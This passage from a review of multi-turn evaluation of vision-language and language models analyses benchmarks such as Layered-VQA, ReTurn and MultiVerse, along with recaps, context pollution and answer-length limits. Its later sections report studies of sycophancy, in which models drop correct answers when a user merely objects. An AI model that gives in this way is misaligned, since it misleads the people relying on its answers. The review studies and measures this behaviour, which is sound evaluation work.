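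The models chose when to answer, so this comparison doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures. The stopping rule may also exaggerate the pattern, because a conversation ends at the first right answer and a successful first attempt is therefore always in its last round.

Later work on text suggests that the loss can be reduced, either by training the model or by rewriting the user's messages. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured losses of at least 31% on mathematics problems delivered in pieces, then recovered 75% to 100% of the gap through training. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a short running memory instead of rereading a growing history. The trained model did better than models without this training even when it was given the full history. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch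 Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reduced the loss without changing the model by adding a mediator that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions.

### Pieces that the model can handle one at a time

Delivering a task over several rounds doesn't always hurt performance. Laban and Hayashi had two models translate a German document, giving them two more sentences each round, and found no loss. The model can translate each sentence almost independently, so it doesn't have to revise its earlier work when new sentences arrive. Asking several complete questions about one photograph, like those about the kitchen, is more similar to this task than to the snowball problem.

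Splitting a task into rounds can even improve accuracy. *ReferFlow* (2026) tests whether models can find a chain of objects in an image and draw a box around each. Models were more accurate when each step came in its own round than when one prompt listed all the steps, and the gap grew with the length of the chain. With a single prompt, the model has to keep track of which step it has reached, whereas in a conversation each message gives it the current step. This advantage outweighed any harm from the model's earlier boxes, which stayed in the history.

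### The same test with pictures

Teja and colleagues extended the sharded test to images with a benchmark called Layered-VQA, which has 300 questions about 93 scenes. They tested eleven open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in sixteen conditions with three runs each. Every scene consists of a background layer and one to five layers that each show an object in its original position on an otherwise empty canvas. When stacked, the layers reproduce the image exactly. Only the model's final reply counts, so a right answer that it later abandons is scored as wrong.

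One question asks what is to the right of a man taking a selfie and in front of a worker on top of a skyscraper. The answer is a red bottle with a black cap. The scene has four layers (the background, the worker, the bottle and the man with the phone), and the question is split into six pieces. The third piece refers only to an object to the right of "the man", although the picture shows two men, and the fourth specifies which one.

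The table shows this question under nine of the conditions. The last column gives the average accuracy of the eleven open-weight models over all 300 questions.

| Condition | What the model gets | Rounds | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Whole question, whole image | 1 | 60.4 |
| Question pieces, one prompt | Six pieces, whole image | 1 | 56.3 |
| Question pieces, sharded | Image and first piece, then one piece per round | 6 | 46.0 |
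| Question pieces, snowball | The same, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 6 | 53.0 |
| Question pieces, recap | Sharded, then the whole question and image again | 7 | 66.8 |
| Image layers, one prompt | Whole question, four layers | 1 | 41.7 |
| Image layers, sharded | Whole question, then one layer per round | 5 | 31.6 |
| Image layers, snowball | The same, with all earlier layers repeated each time | 5 | 41.5 |
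| Image layers, recap | Sharded, then the whole image | 6 | 65.9 |

### What the rounds cost

The paper's title attributes the drop in scores to "composition, not conversation". In support, the paper reports that splitting the question lowers scores by 4.1 points and splitting the image lowers them by 18.7. But both figures compare one single-round prompt with another, so neither includes a conversation. Spreading the pieces over several rounds lowers scores by a further 10.3 points for the question and 10.1 for the image. The rounds therefore account for more than two-thirds of the 14.4 points lost when the question arrives bit by bit. The title fits the image results better, since splitting the image accounts for 18.7 of the 28.8 points lost.

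The extra ten points also reflect a difference in instructions, not only the division into rounds. In the single-prompt conditions, the model was instructed to give only the answer. In the conversations, it was instructed to either answer or ask one clarifying question in each reply, and it got no credit if it ended on a question.

The simulated user is another possible cause. When the question came in pieces, the model under test also played the user, with instructions to reword each piece in a hurried, casual style. A weak model may have garbled the pieces, which could explain part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's drop from 33.4% with the pieces in one prompt to 14.2% over several rounds. Rewording can't explain the loss with image layers, because a fixed script revealed those.

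The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Full | Question pieces, one prompt | Question pieces, sharded | Image layers, one prompt | Image layers, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.3 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.9 | 68.1 | 72.1 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.7 | 67.9 | 53.3 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
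| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.9 | 54.9 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 32.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 46.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate model, loses only 2.7 points when the question is split over several rounds and 2.6 when the image is. Accuracy alone doesn't predict the loss, however. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-VL-8B are about equally accurate with the full prompt, but splitting the question lowers Qwen3.6-27B's score by 16.4 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by only 0.8.

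Gemini's small loss contrasts with the text study, where the best models of early 2025 lost as much as the others. Newer models may cope better. The tasks also differ, since a short answer about a picture is easier to replace than a half-finished program. Teja and colleagues also told the models that the request might arrive in parts, while Laban and Hayashi deliberately did not.

Answers were also less reliable when the question came over several rounds. The share of questions that a model got right in some of its three runs and wrong in others rose from 29.0% to 43.7%.

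### Why layers are harder than the whole image

With all the layers in one prompt, the loss grows from 5.0 points for scenes with two layers to 26.9 for scenes with six. The loss is 25.9 points on questions about relations between objects, about twice as much as on questions about a single object. Accuracy on counting questions falls from 64.2% to 29.8%, even though the objects are already separated.

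Teja and colleagues conclude that the models can't put the scene back together. Another possibility is that the models have rarely seen lone objects on empty canvases and read them poorly. They reject this explanation because adding the layers next to the whole image lowers scores by only 1.7 points. But a model given the whole image can ignore the layers, so this comparison doesn't show that it can read them. The layers do contain enough information, since Gemini 3.7 Flash loses just 1.2 points with them.

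The order of the layers also matters. The open-weight models scored 41.0% when the relevant layers came last and 26.5% when they came first. The paper attributes the lower score to the evidence coming before the question, but in its schedule the question comes first in both conditions. The conditions differ in which layer comes just before the final reply. A model may change or withdraw a correct answer after an irrelevant layer.

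Two further conditions split both the question and the image into pieces. Accuracy was 34.4% when each piece of the question came with the image layers it referred to and 36.5% when it came with the wrong layers, so matching them didn't help. Both scores are slightly higher than the 31.6% for splitting the image alone, so the loss from splitting the question doesn't add to the loss from splitting the image.

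### Repeating the pieces

The snowball condition repeats all earlier pieces in each round to test whether the models lose track of them. When the pieces are image layers, this repetition brings accuracy back to 41.5%, nearly identical to the score with all layers in one prompt. Splitting the layers over several rounds therefore seems to hurt mainly because the earlier ones are too far back when the model answers. When the pieces are parts of the question, repetition recovers 7.0 of the 10.3 points lost.

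Repetition recovered less of the lost performance on text. GPT-4o rose from 59.1% to 65.3% with a snowball and to 76.6% with a recap, still far below its 93.0% with the full instruction. Laban and Hayashi point out that a recap is unrealistic in ordinary use, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Evaluators can always add a recap because they know when the last message is coming.

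### Why a recap can beat asking once

On Layered-VQA, the open-weight models scored about six points higher after a recap than when they got the whole question and image once, and ten of the eleven improved in each version. A recap adds no new information about the scene, so the gain must come from how the models use the information they already have.

Repetition is one possible explanation. Abhinandan and colleagues included the image and the question twice in a single prompt. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to similar images, this raised the share of groups that Qwen3-VL-8B got entirely right from 31.8% to 40.3%. The model can process each patch in the second copy of the image using the whole first copy and the question. The recap of a sharded question also repeats the image, so it could help in the same way.

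But the other recap gains nearly as much with less repetition. Its schedule shows the whole image only once, in the last round, and doesn't repeat the question. The layers may serve as a partial first copy of the image, but something else probably contributes to the gain.

A new message from the user may be enough to make a model look at the image again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models by swapping an image they had already reasoned about for a similar one with a different answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking answered 88.8% of questions correctly when it saw only the second image. After the swap, its accuracy was 34.1% if its own reasoning continued with a remark about checking the image again, but 85.4% if the user asked for the check in a new round. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B recovered only about half of its loss after the user's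 request. Attention to the image also rose more after the user's request than after the model's own remark.

The recap and full conditions also differ in their instructions, and after a recap the model can see its own earlier attempts. Two more conditions would help separate these causes. One would present the whole question and image in one round with the conversation's instructions, and the other would send the same complete prompt twice in a row. Without these conditions, the higher score doesn't show that receiving the pieces first was useful. The two commercial models gained little or nothing. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.0% after either recap, compared with 86.2% for the full prompt.

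### Early answers about pictures

On Layered-VQA, the models also tended to answer early, but waiting helped less than it did on text. The table shows average accuracy by when the model first tried an answer.

| First attempt, by fifth of the conversation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 15 models | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Layered-VQA, 11 open-weight models | 38.8 | 45.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
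| Layered-VQA, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86.5 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 85.7 |

For the open-weight models, a first attempt in the last fifth of the conversation is almost as bad as one in the first fifth. Teja and colleagues suggest that a model that still hasn't answered by then usually couldn't piece the scene together. Answering early doesn't visibly hurt Gemini 3.7 Flash's performance.

The paper contradicts itself on when models usually commit. The main text says that all of them commit most often in the first fifth, but the appendix says that ten of the eleven open-weight models commit most often in the second fifth. The appendix is more plausible, because when the image arrives in layers, the first round contains the question but no picture.

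Early answers in this setup are also weak evidence of haste, because the instructions tell the model to answer "as soon as the information allows it" and to keep answering in later rounds. According to the appendix, however, nothing in the prompt calls for an answer. To find out whether early answers cause errors, an evaluator would have to make models commit to an answer at a fixed round, which the authors leave for future work.

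### Right answers before the evidence

Because the benchmark records which layers a question depends on, it can show when a model answers correctly before those layers have arrived. Roughly a third of the open-weight models' right answers came too early in this sense, though the paper gives two sets of figures. In its main results, leaving out these answers lowers accuracy from 42.0% to 27.0%, so about 36% of right answers came too early. (The share is 39% in the conditions that reveal only the image in pieces.) The appendix text and the conclusion instead give a drop from 40.1% to 28.7%, or about 28% of right answers. The higher figure is better supported, because the averages in the main results match the table of individual models.

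The same discrepancy undermines one of the paper's explanations. According to the appendix text, early correct answers become much rarer, at 15.3%, when each round adds both a piece of the question and a layer. In the table, the figure for those conditions is 36.2%, slightly below the 39.3% for revealing only the image in pieces but above the 29.8% for changing the order of the layers.

Many of these answers are probably guesses based on what such scenes usually contain, or on the few objects already visible. A condition with no image would have shown how often a guess succeeds, but the sixteen conditions don't include one. The final answer may still have support even if the model guessed early. By the last round, the model has received all the layers it needs, and it may have kept its answer because they confirmed it.

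### What earlier replies leave out

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's earlier replies can replace the image. In their two-round task, the model first has to say which quarter of a computer-generated scene contains a particular object, such as the only yellow star. It then has to count the objects of a certain colour in that quarter, reasoning step by step. The researchers supplied the first reply themselves and blocked the model's attention to the image during the second.

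Blocking the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy if the first reply named only the correct quarter, but made almost no difference if the reply also listed the objects there by colour and shape. A list of the same length without the colours didn't prevent the drop. Within the second reply, the model similarly needed the image only until it had written down the relevant colours.

A correct early reply can therefore be of little use later if it omits what the next question needs. The Layered-VQA instructions limited replies to short phrases, with no more description of the images than the answer required, so the replies kept little of what each layer showed. Models might lose less information if they described each layer as it arrived, but Teja and colleagues didn't test this.

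Written descriptions matter even more on systems that discard visual tokens between rounds. In an example from *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026), the system discards the tokens for a clock that the model never mentioned, so the model has no record of the clock when the user asks for the time.

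## Earlier answers and images in a conversation

When every exchange in a conversation is complete, as with the three questions about the kitchen, the model doesn't have to piece a question together from several messages. The earlier exchanges can still change a later answer. They may contain something needed for the new request, such as a photograph, or an answer that is no longer correct. A mistake in an earlier reply also stays in the history, and the model may build on it.

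### Four ways to depend on the history

Sun, Gu and colleagues created the ReTurn benchmark to test whether models can use the part of the history they need and ignore the rest. It has 7,000 tasks built on short video clips, and the answer depends on the picture in half of the tasks and on the sound in the other half. The user sends a new clip in each round, and only the model's last reply counts.

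The last request always combines material from two rounds. The model has to either apply an earlier question to the current clip or answer a new question about an earlier clip. If a(q, m) is the right answer to question q about clip m, the two targets are

> a(earlier question, current clip)
>
> a(current question, earlier clip)

Each target has an easier and a harder version, which makes four operations. In the examples below, the right answer is always "red".

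| Operation | Earlier clip | Current clip | Last request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | Red kettle | Another red kettle | Answer my first question for this clip |
| Reground | Blue kettle | Red kettle | Answer my first question for this clip |
| Retrieve | Red kettle | Dog in a park | What colour is the kettle in the first clip? |
| Rebind | Red kettle | Blue kettle | What colour is the kettle in the first clip? |

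The first question in the Reconfirm and Reground examples is "What colour is the kettle?" A model can pass Reconfirm by repeating its earlier reply without looking at the new clip, but in Reground that reply is out of date. In Rebind, the current clip suggests a plausible wrong answer, while in Retrieve it is less likely to distract the model from the right one.

Each task also has a matched single-turn version that gives the model only the right clip and the complete question, to test whether it can answer the question at all.

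### Short and long conversations

The researchers tested 13 models on 5,000 of the tasks. Six of the models take both video and sound, four take only images and video, and three take only sound. With open-ended questions, median accuracy fell from 93.7% in the single-turn version to 72.3% in conversation. Every model lost accuracy, and the drop ranged from 6.7 points for Qwen3.7-Plus to 45.2 for MiMo-Audio.

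Most of the loss came from longer conversations, with a median loss of 6.8 points over two rounds and 34.5 points over five. Models also did far worse on the harder operations in the five-round conversations, where median accuracy was 79.5% on Reconfirm but 48.5% on Reground, and 78.9% on Retrieve but 19.9% on Rebind.

These medians include tasks that depend on sound. The table shows results for the four vision-language models, which saw silent video, in five-round conversations. In the single-turn version, they answered 81% to 96% of the same open-ended questions correctly.

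| Model | Reconfirm | Reground | Retrieve | Rebind | Reconfirm, multiple choice | Reground, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 89.4 | 64.1 | 92.7 | 79.2 | 95.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 80.1 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 23.0 | 93.9 | 32.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 79.5 | 28.8 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 93.3 | 8.0 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 8.7 | 7.7 | 73.8 | 37.1 | 92.9 | 12.2 |

All four did better on Rebind than the overall median of 19.9%. Sound probably explains part of this, since all six models that take both video and sound lost more on Rebind when the answer depended on the sound.

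The five-round conversations differ from the two-round ones in content as well as length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rounds. In a closer test on 531 Rebind tasks, the researchers removed one earlier round or added one with a neutral clip. Qwen3-Omni scored 79.7% with a round removed and 44.4% with one added, while Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 71.9% in both cases. Extra rounds seem to lower some models' scores much more than others', but adding or removing a round also changed the amount of material and sometimes the position of the target clip.

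### Outdated answers in multiple-choice questions

Across all tasks, a model's accuracy in conversation was usually similar for open-ended and multiple-choice questions, with a median difference of 2.5 points. On Reground the median difference was 24.4 points, and 11 of the 13 models did worse with multiple choice. Qwen3-Omni scored 77.3% overall in both formats, but on Reground it scored 81.8% with open-ended questions and 57.8% with multiple choice.

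Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the 8.0% and 12.2% in the last column are too low to come from guessing. MiniCPM-V 4.5 and InternVL3.5 must have consistently preferred a wrong option, most likely the one that was right for the earlier clip. Their high scores on Reconfirm, where the old answer is still right, fit this explanation.

InternVL3.5 got only 8.7% right on Reconfirm in the open-ended format, even though repeating a correct earlier answer would have been enough. This score needs a different explanation, and the model may have failed to identify which question the user meant.

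### Restating the question and the options

To find out why models fail on Reground, Sun, Gu and colleagues asked three of them to recall the earlier question. Qwen3-Omni recalled it in 96.8% of cases but answered only 81.8% of the open-ended tasks correctly. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash recalled it in 99.8% of cases but answered only 84.1% correctly. MiniCPM-o 4.5 recalled it in 60.5% of cases and scored 58.3%.

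The researchers then gave the models a recap by repeating the earlier question in the last prompt. This raised the three scores to 95.2%, 96.4% and 92.6%. Compared with the conversation without a recap, the repair rate was between 79% and 85% and the damage rate was at most 1.6%. Few prompt changes in this research repair so many answers with so little damage. The recap helps even models that can recall the question almost perfectly.

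Neutralising the old answer in the history did not have the same effect. Open-ended accuracy fell by 2.6 points for Qwen3-Omni and 13.1 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, and rose by 0.5 for MiniCPM-o 4.5. If models failed mainly by copying the text of the old answer, neutralising it should have helped. The old clip was still in the history, so a model could have worked out the outdated answer again from there. The old answer may also have reminded models what kind of answer the question needs.

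In multiple-choice tasks, the last request leaves out the options as well as the question, and the model has to find both in the history. The researchers separated the two on 128 Reground tasks:

| Repeated in the last prompt | Qwen3-Omni (%) | MiniCPM-o 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.8 | 29.7 |
| Question | 72.7 | 42.2 |
| Options | 99.2 | 92.2 |
| Both | 98.4 | 96.1 |

Repeating the options helped far more than repeating the question, and for Qwen3-Omni repeating the options was enough by itself. This may help because the model no longer has to remember which letter stands for which answer. The options also hint at the question, since a list of four colours makes it fairly clear that the question is about a colour. The study doesn't separate these explanations. A multiple-choice question that refers back to earlier options partly tests whether the model remembers them.

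### Answering from the wrong clip

Rebind gives the question in full, so the difficulty must lie in using the right clip. Removing the current clip raised Qwen3-Omni's open-ended accuracy from 52.7% to 92.2% and MiniCPM-o 4.5's from 35.0% to 87.8%. But removing the clip also gives the model less to process, so these gains don't prove that its content was misleading.

The researchers therefore replaced the clip in that position with one that supports a different wrong answer. In the kettle example, this would mean replacing the blue kettle with a green one. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy barely changed, from 539 correct answers out of 1,024 to 529. But it gave the new clip's answer 374 times after the swap, compared with once before. The model was often describing whichever clip was in that position, which the two accuracy scores don't show.

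The other models gave the new clip's answer less often, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 136 times and MiniCPM-o 4.5 only 97 times. Yet MiniCPM-o 4.5 is the least accurate of the three on Rebind, so many of its errors must have another cause.

Training has recovered only a small part of the loss so far. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni on about 1,000 examples from two-round conversations raised its accuracy on open-ended questions in conversation from 77.3% to 80.7%. It corrected 261 wrong answers but made 90 right answers wrong. The fine-tuned model still got only 26.2% of five-round Rebind tasks right.

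### Limits of the ReTurn results

ReTurn's last requests are designed to depend on the conversation history. The kitchen questions make sense on their own, so a model that fails at Rebind could still answer all of them correctly in a conversation. The fall from 93.7% to 72.3% measures how hard it is to find and combine earlier material, and doesn't show how much asking questions over several rounds lowers performance in general.

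Sun, Gu and colleagues also developed the tasks to be easy to answer directly and to show measurable effects of history, mostly by testing them on Qwen3-Omni. Tasks chosen this way will tend to have a high single-turn score and a large drop when history is added, so the benchmark is good at revealing failures but poor at estimating how common they are.

The size of the drop also depends on the grader. When a second model regraded a sample of open-ended answers from three models using simpler rules, the estimated loss shrank from 17.3 to 10.8 points for Qwen3-Omni, from 32.5 to 29.2 for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and from 7.6 to 5.6 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. All three models still lost points, but no human checked the answer key or the grades, so the exact figures are uncertain.

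### Replacing earlier replies with correct ones

In ReTurn, models keep their own earlier replies, so mistakes in those replies could cause some of the loss. Teacher forcing can test this in conversations, as it has already shown how earlier answers affect later ones in tests with several objects.

*OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as video assistants, using 300 videos in which a user asks for help with a task such as making coffee, often over several rounds. The researchers replaced all the earlier replies of the open-weight models with reference answers before asking for the next reply. Scores improved in some cases, but the researchers write that the improvement "is not always obvious". The models quickly copied the brief style of the reference answers but failed to connect the content of those answers with the video.

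This suggests that errors carried forward are not the main reason these models do badly in later rounds, but the evidence is fairly weak. The scoring rules penalise unnecessary detail, so a model could gain points just by imitating the shorter answers. The researchers also discarded the oldest part of a conversation when it became too long for a model, and correct earlier replies can't help much if the model has lost them or the scenes they describe. The Qwen models could hold only about 80 seconds of video, while the average video in the step-tracking tasks lasts about four minutes.

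### Dialogue benchmarks without a single-round version

Most benchmarks for visual dialogue use ordinary conversations. In *MultiVerse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 647 conversations of about four rounds each, based on images from 12 older benchmarks. In one conversation, a user asks for help with the equation of a V-shaped graph and then asks how changing the equation would affect the graph. GPT-4o checks each reply against a list of yes/no criteria and grades its quality from 10 to 100. The final score is the grade multiplied by the share of criteria met.

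GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 18 models, 49.6. The paper describes this as a success rate of only 50%, but the score is the share of criteria met multiplied by a quality grade, which makes it lower than either measure. A reply that meets 70% of the criteria and gets a quality grade of 70 scores only 49.

By default, the model is given GPT-4o's earlier replies in place of its own. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score then rose from 9.1 in the first round to 31.8 in the fourth, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 52.1 to 46.2. Each round uses a different question, and GPT-4o was instructed to make the questions progressively harder, so these changes don't show that conversation helps one model and hurts the other. The earlier replies also give the model examples of GPT-4o's writing, which could raise its grade because GPT-4o grades the answers using its own as a reference.

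Lee and colleagues also tested the models with their own earlier replies in the history. Scores were much lower, with the largest drop, 44.64%, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. (It is unclear from the main text whether this is in points or relative to the original score.) This test keeps the questions the same, unlike the comparison between rounds, so it shows that the replies in the history affect scores. But the replies differ in correctness and style, and Lee and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the large drop for the Qwen2.5-VL models.

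MultiVerse has no matched single-round version. To measure how the earlier rounds affect the answer to the fourth question, an evaluator would have to ask that question in a fresh conversation, with the same image and reworded to make sense alone. Sun, Gu and colleagues list eight earlier multi-round benchmarks, five of them with images or video, and only Laban and Hayashi's text benchmark has such a version. Layered-VQA, which is not on the list, also has one. The benchmarks without one can rank models by how well they handle a conversation, but a low score could mean that the questions were hard, that the earlier rounds made the model's answers worse, or both.

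Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, propose making evaluations even more realistic by replacing fixed tests with dynamic conversations. If later questions depend on what the model has said, two models will no longer get the same questions, and matched versions become even harder to create.

### Leaving out the model's replies

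Another way to test the influence of earlier replies is to remove them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues did this with real text conversations from public chat logs in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open-weight models, and GPT-5 judged which of two replies was better.

Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it in full, and sometimes better. Replacing the replies with a placeholder while keeping all the user's messages made answers only slightly worse, but removing the whole history made them much worse. About 36% of the later prompts made sense on their own, which helps explain why so little history was enough. In the main experiments, however, the earlier replies came from the chat logs, so most of the models had not written them.

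The researchers use the term "context pollution" for cases where a model wrongly carries material from an earlier reply into a later one. In one case, a user asked for code that groups data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code. A judge model found context pollution in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%).

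To test whether the length of the history caused the pollution, the researchers replaced the earlier replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length. The judge found no pollution in any of the new replies, but this is limited evidence against length as the cause. The result follows partly from the definition of pollution, since a model can't carry over an earlier mistake that is no longer in the history. The researchers also reran only cases with pollution, and they didn't rerun them with the original history to see how often the pollution would disappear by chance.

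Removing the model's earlier replies helped most clearly in mathematics problems given one piece at a time, where it recovered part of the lost accuracy. Some models had invented a detail in an early reply and kept using it. In visual conversations, removing replies could do more harm in systems that discard visual tokens between rounds.

### Challenging the same answer repeatedly

An evaluator can also keep the question and picture the same and challenge the model's answer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ask Again, Then Fail*, found that language models often wavered on text questions even when their first answer was right. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Calling a Spade a Heart*, found that accuracy fell sharply when users denied correct answers about images. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* reports the same problem in video models, including ones that were accurate at first.

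*Just Keep Prompting* (Moezzi, Galoaa and colleagues, 2026) continued the challenge for up to ten rounds. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B on video questions from STAR, using three kinds of follow-up. The wording comes from the *Gaslight Turing Test*, a leaderboard by the same group, the Augmented Cognition Lab.

| Strategy | Follow-up in each round |
|---|---|
| Adversarial negation | A flat rejection that begins "No, I disagree" |
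| Pure Socratic | A request to reconsider: "Are you sure about your previous answer?" |
| Context-aware Socratic | The same kind of question, with a summary of the model's earlier reasoning |

Testing three models on 80 questions with three strategies produced 720 conversations. Overall accuracy changed only modestly between the first answer and the last, but within individual conversations answers changed between right and wrong, in many cases repeatedly. GPT-4o was the least stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was comparatively stable but used many tokens. Qwen3-VL-30B had the highest final accuracy but became confidently wrong when the user contradicted it directly.

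Evaluators need to look at every round, because comparing only the first and last answers can hide even extreme instability. Suppose a model switches between the same two answers every time the user objects. After ten objections it is back at its original answer, so its total score is the same, although it has switched ten times.

All three models are now old, and the summary findings don't show how much each strategy contributed. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven frontier text models arguments against their answers and also found large differences in how often they abandoned correct ones, even among models with similar accuracy. Presenting an argument as the model's own made it more effective.

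### Correcting a mistake or giving in

A model should sometimes change its answer. If it counts three cups and the user points out a fourth behind the kettle, it can check the photograph and correct itself. If the user says only "I disagree", the user has pointed to nothing new in the photograph that would justify a change. Changing a correct answer to agree with the user is a form of sycophancy.

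In everyday use, even a bare objection can be reasonable evidence that an answer is wrong, because people object more often to wrong answers. In these tests, the same objection follows right and wrong answers alike, so it gives no information about which answers are wrong, but the model has no way to detect this.

A repaired answer doesn't show that the model looked again, either. On a question with n options, a model that picks a different option at random after every objection will repair

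> 1 / (n − 1)

of its wrong answers after one objection. That is a third with four options and all of them on yes/no questions. It will also damage every right answer. An evaluator therefore needs both the repair rate and the damage rate, with the first answer as the baseline, as well as a control conversation with a neutral follow-up to show how many answers change anyway.

The leaderboard's main score doesn't make this distinction. It is

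> final accuracy × (1 − flip rate)

where the flip rate is the share of conversations in which the model changed its answer at least once, in either direction. A model that gets 80% of answers right and never changes them scores 80%. One that starts at 60%, corrects a third as many again and also ends at 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, although all its changes were improvements.

Varying the reasons the user gives can help separate persuasion from pressure. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a study of text models, used objections with full reasoning, with half of the reasoning removed, with only a different answer, and with just "Are you sure?" If a model changes its answer as often after "Are you sure?" as after a full argument, the quality of the argument can't explain the changes. A persuasive argument can still be wrong, so the evaluator should include both correct and incorrect arguments.

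For image questions, the model's written reasoning may also help show how pressure affected its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) checks whether the reasoning adopts the user's suggested answer and whether the model describes the image differently than it did without pressure. A model that still describes four cups but agrees that there are three is giving in. If it now describes only three, the pressure has changed its description of the image as well as its answer.

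Measuring these effects requires at least two rounds. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) first asks the model for a moral judgement about an image, then disagrees with that judgement while keeping the image the same. If the first prompt already included the user's opinion, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model had changed its answer or would have given that answer anyway. For this purpose, a single-round version can serve only as a baseline.

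## Length limits and answer formats

Most prompts in these experiments also restricted the reply, for example to one letter, one numbered line or a short phrase. Short answers use fewer tokens and are easier to grade. But a restriction can change the answer, and its effect depends on how many questions it covers.

### Four kinds of limit

| Restriction | Example | What it mainly removes |
|---|---|---|
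| One-word answer | "Answer in one word" | Visible reasoning, explanation and hedging |
| Word or character limit | "Use at most 60 words" | Detail, and reasoning if the limit is tight |
| Request for concision | "Be as concise as possible" | Whatever the model treats as least important |
| Hard cap on tokens | Generation stops after 64 tokens | The end of the reply |

The first three are instructions, which a model can take into account while it writes, though it may fail to follow them. A hard cap is a software setting that the model usually has no information about. If a model lists everything on the kitchen table before it counts the cups, the cap may cut off the reply before the count. With a one-word limit, "Three, or four if that's a cup behind the kettle" becomes "three", and the evaluator no longer sees that the model was unsure.

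Leaving out an explanation doesn't always lower accuracy, because text can only affect the tokens after it. In the chart experiment described earlier, a fine-tuned model did better when it wrote the chart's values before its answer, but writing them afterwards hardly helped. A length limit is therefore most likely to lower accuracy when it removes text that would have come before the answer.

A hard cap on length can make a model look more accurate. In *RITUAL*, Woo, Jang and colleagues (2024) had models describe 500 photographs and measured how many of the objects mentioned weren't in the pictures. To save computation, they stopped each description after 64 tokens. Longer captions tend to contain more invented objects, according to research cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026). If most of the errors come towards the end, the cap keeps many of them out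 of the count.

### One limit for several questions

Suppose an evaluator limits each reply to 60 words and has five questions about an image of a kitchen. If the evaluator asks them all in one prompt, the model has an average of 12 words per answer, but over five rounds it has 60. If the model does better over five rounds, the extra words may be the reason.

The same limit also produces histories of different lengths. By the fifth question, the model's earlier answers total about 48 words in the single-round version and up to 240 in the conversation. Setting the limit per answer, for example at 12 words in both versions, avoids both problems.

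Guo, Huang and colleagues attached their format rules to individual questions. For example, a colour question came with a list of eleven permitted colours, and a counting question had to be answered in digits. Each question kept its rule whether the model got it alone or with fifteen others.

In Layered-VQA, questions or images arrive in pieces. Teja and colleagues report that single-round answers averaged 18 characters, while first attempts in conversations were three to five times as long. When the question arrived in pieces, first attempts averaged 86 characters and tenth attempts 57. They conclude that a model given part of a question pads its reply immediately. However, only the single-round prompt asked for the answer alone, so the instructions may explain much of the difference.

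None of these experiments varies both the number of rounds and the length limit, so they can't show how much the effect of the rounds depends on the limit. Guo, Huang and colleagues changed the number of questions and kept the format fixed. Teja and colleagues changed the rounds without a common length limit. The experiments on length instructions below use single prompts.

### The one-word instruction

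Woo and colleagues also tested the instruction "Please answer this question in one word" on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. They used 3,000 POPE questions, which ask whether an object is in a photograph. The right answer to half of them was "yes". The counts below for the one-word version are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, model answers yes | 1,291 | 1,092 |
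| Object present, model answers no | 209 | 408 |
| Object absent, model answers yes | 267 | 93 |
| Object absent, model answers no | 1,233 | 1,407 |
| Accuracy (%) | 84.1 | 83.3 |

With the instruction, about 60% of the answers were "no", up from 48%. The model missed nearly twice as many objects but reported far fewer that weren't there, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. At least 199 answers changed from right to wrong and at least 174 from wrong to right, together one answer in eight.

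This probably happened because the instruction shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", not because the model lost the chance to reason. In the paper's examples, unrestricted replies begin with one of those words and only then give a reason, which is too late to affect the answer. In an experiment described earlier, an irrelevant Wikipedia passage also pushed this model towards "no" on POPE.

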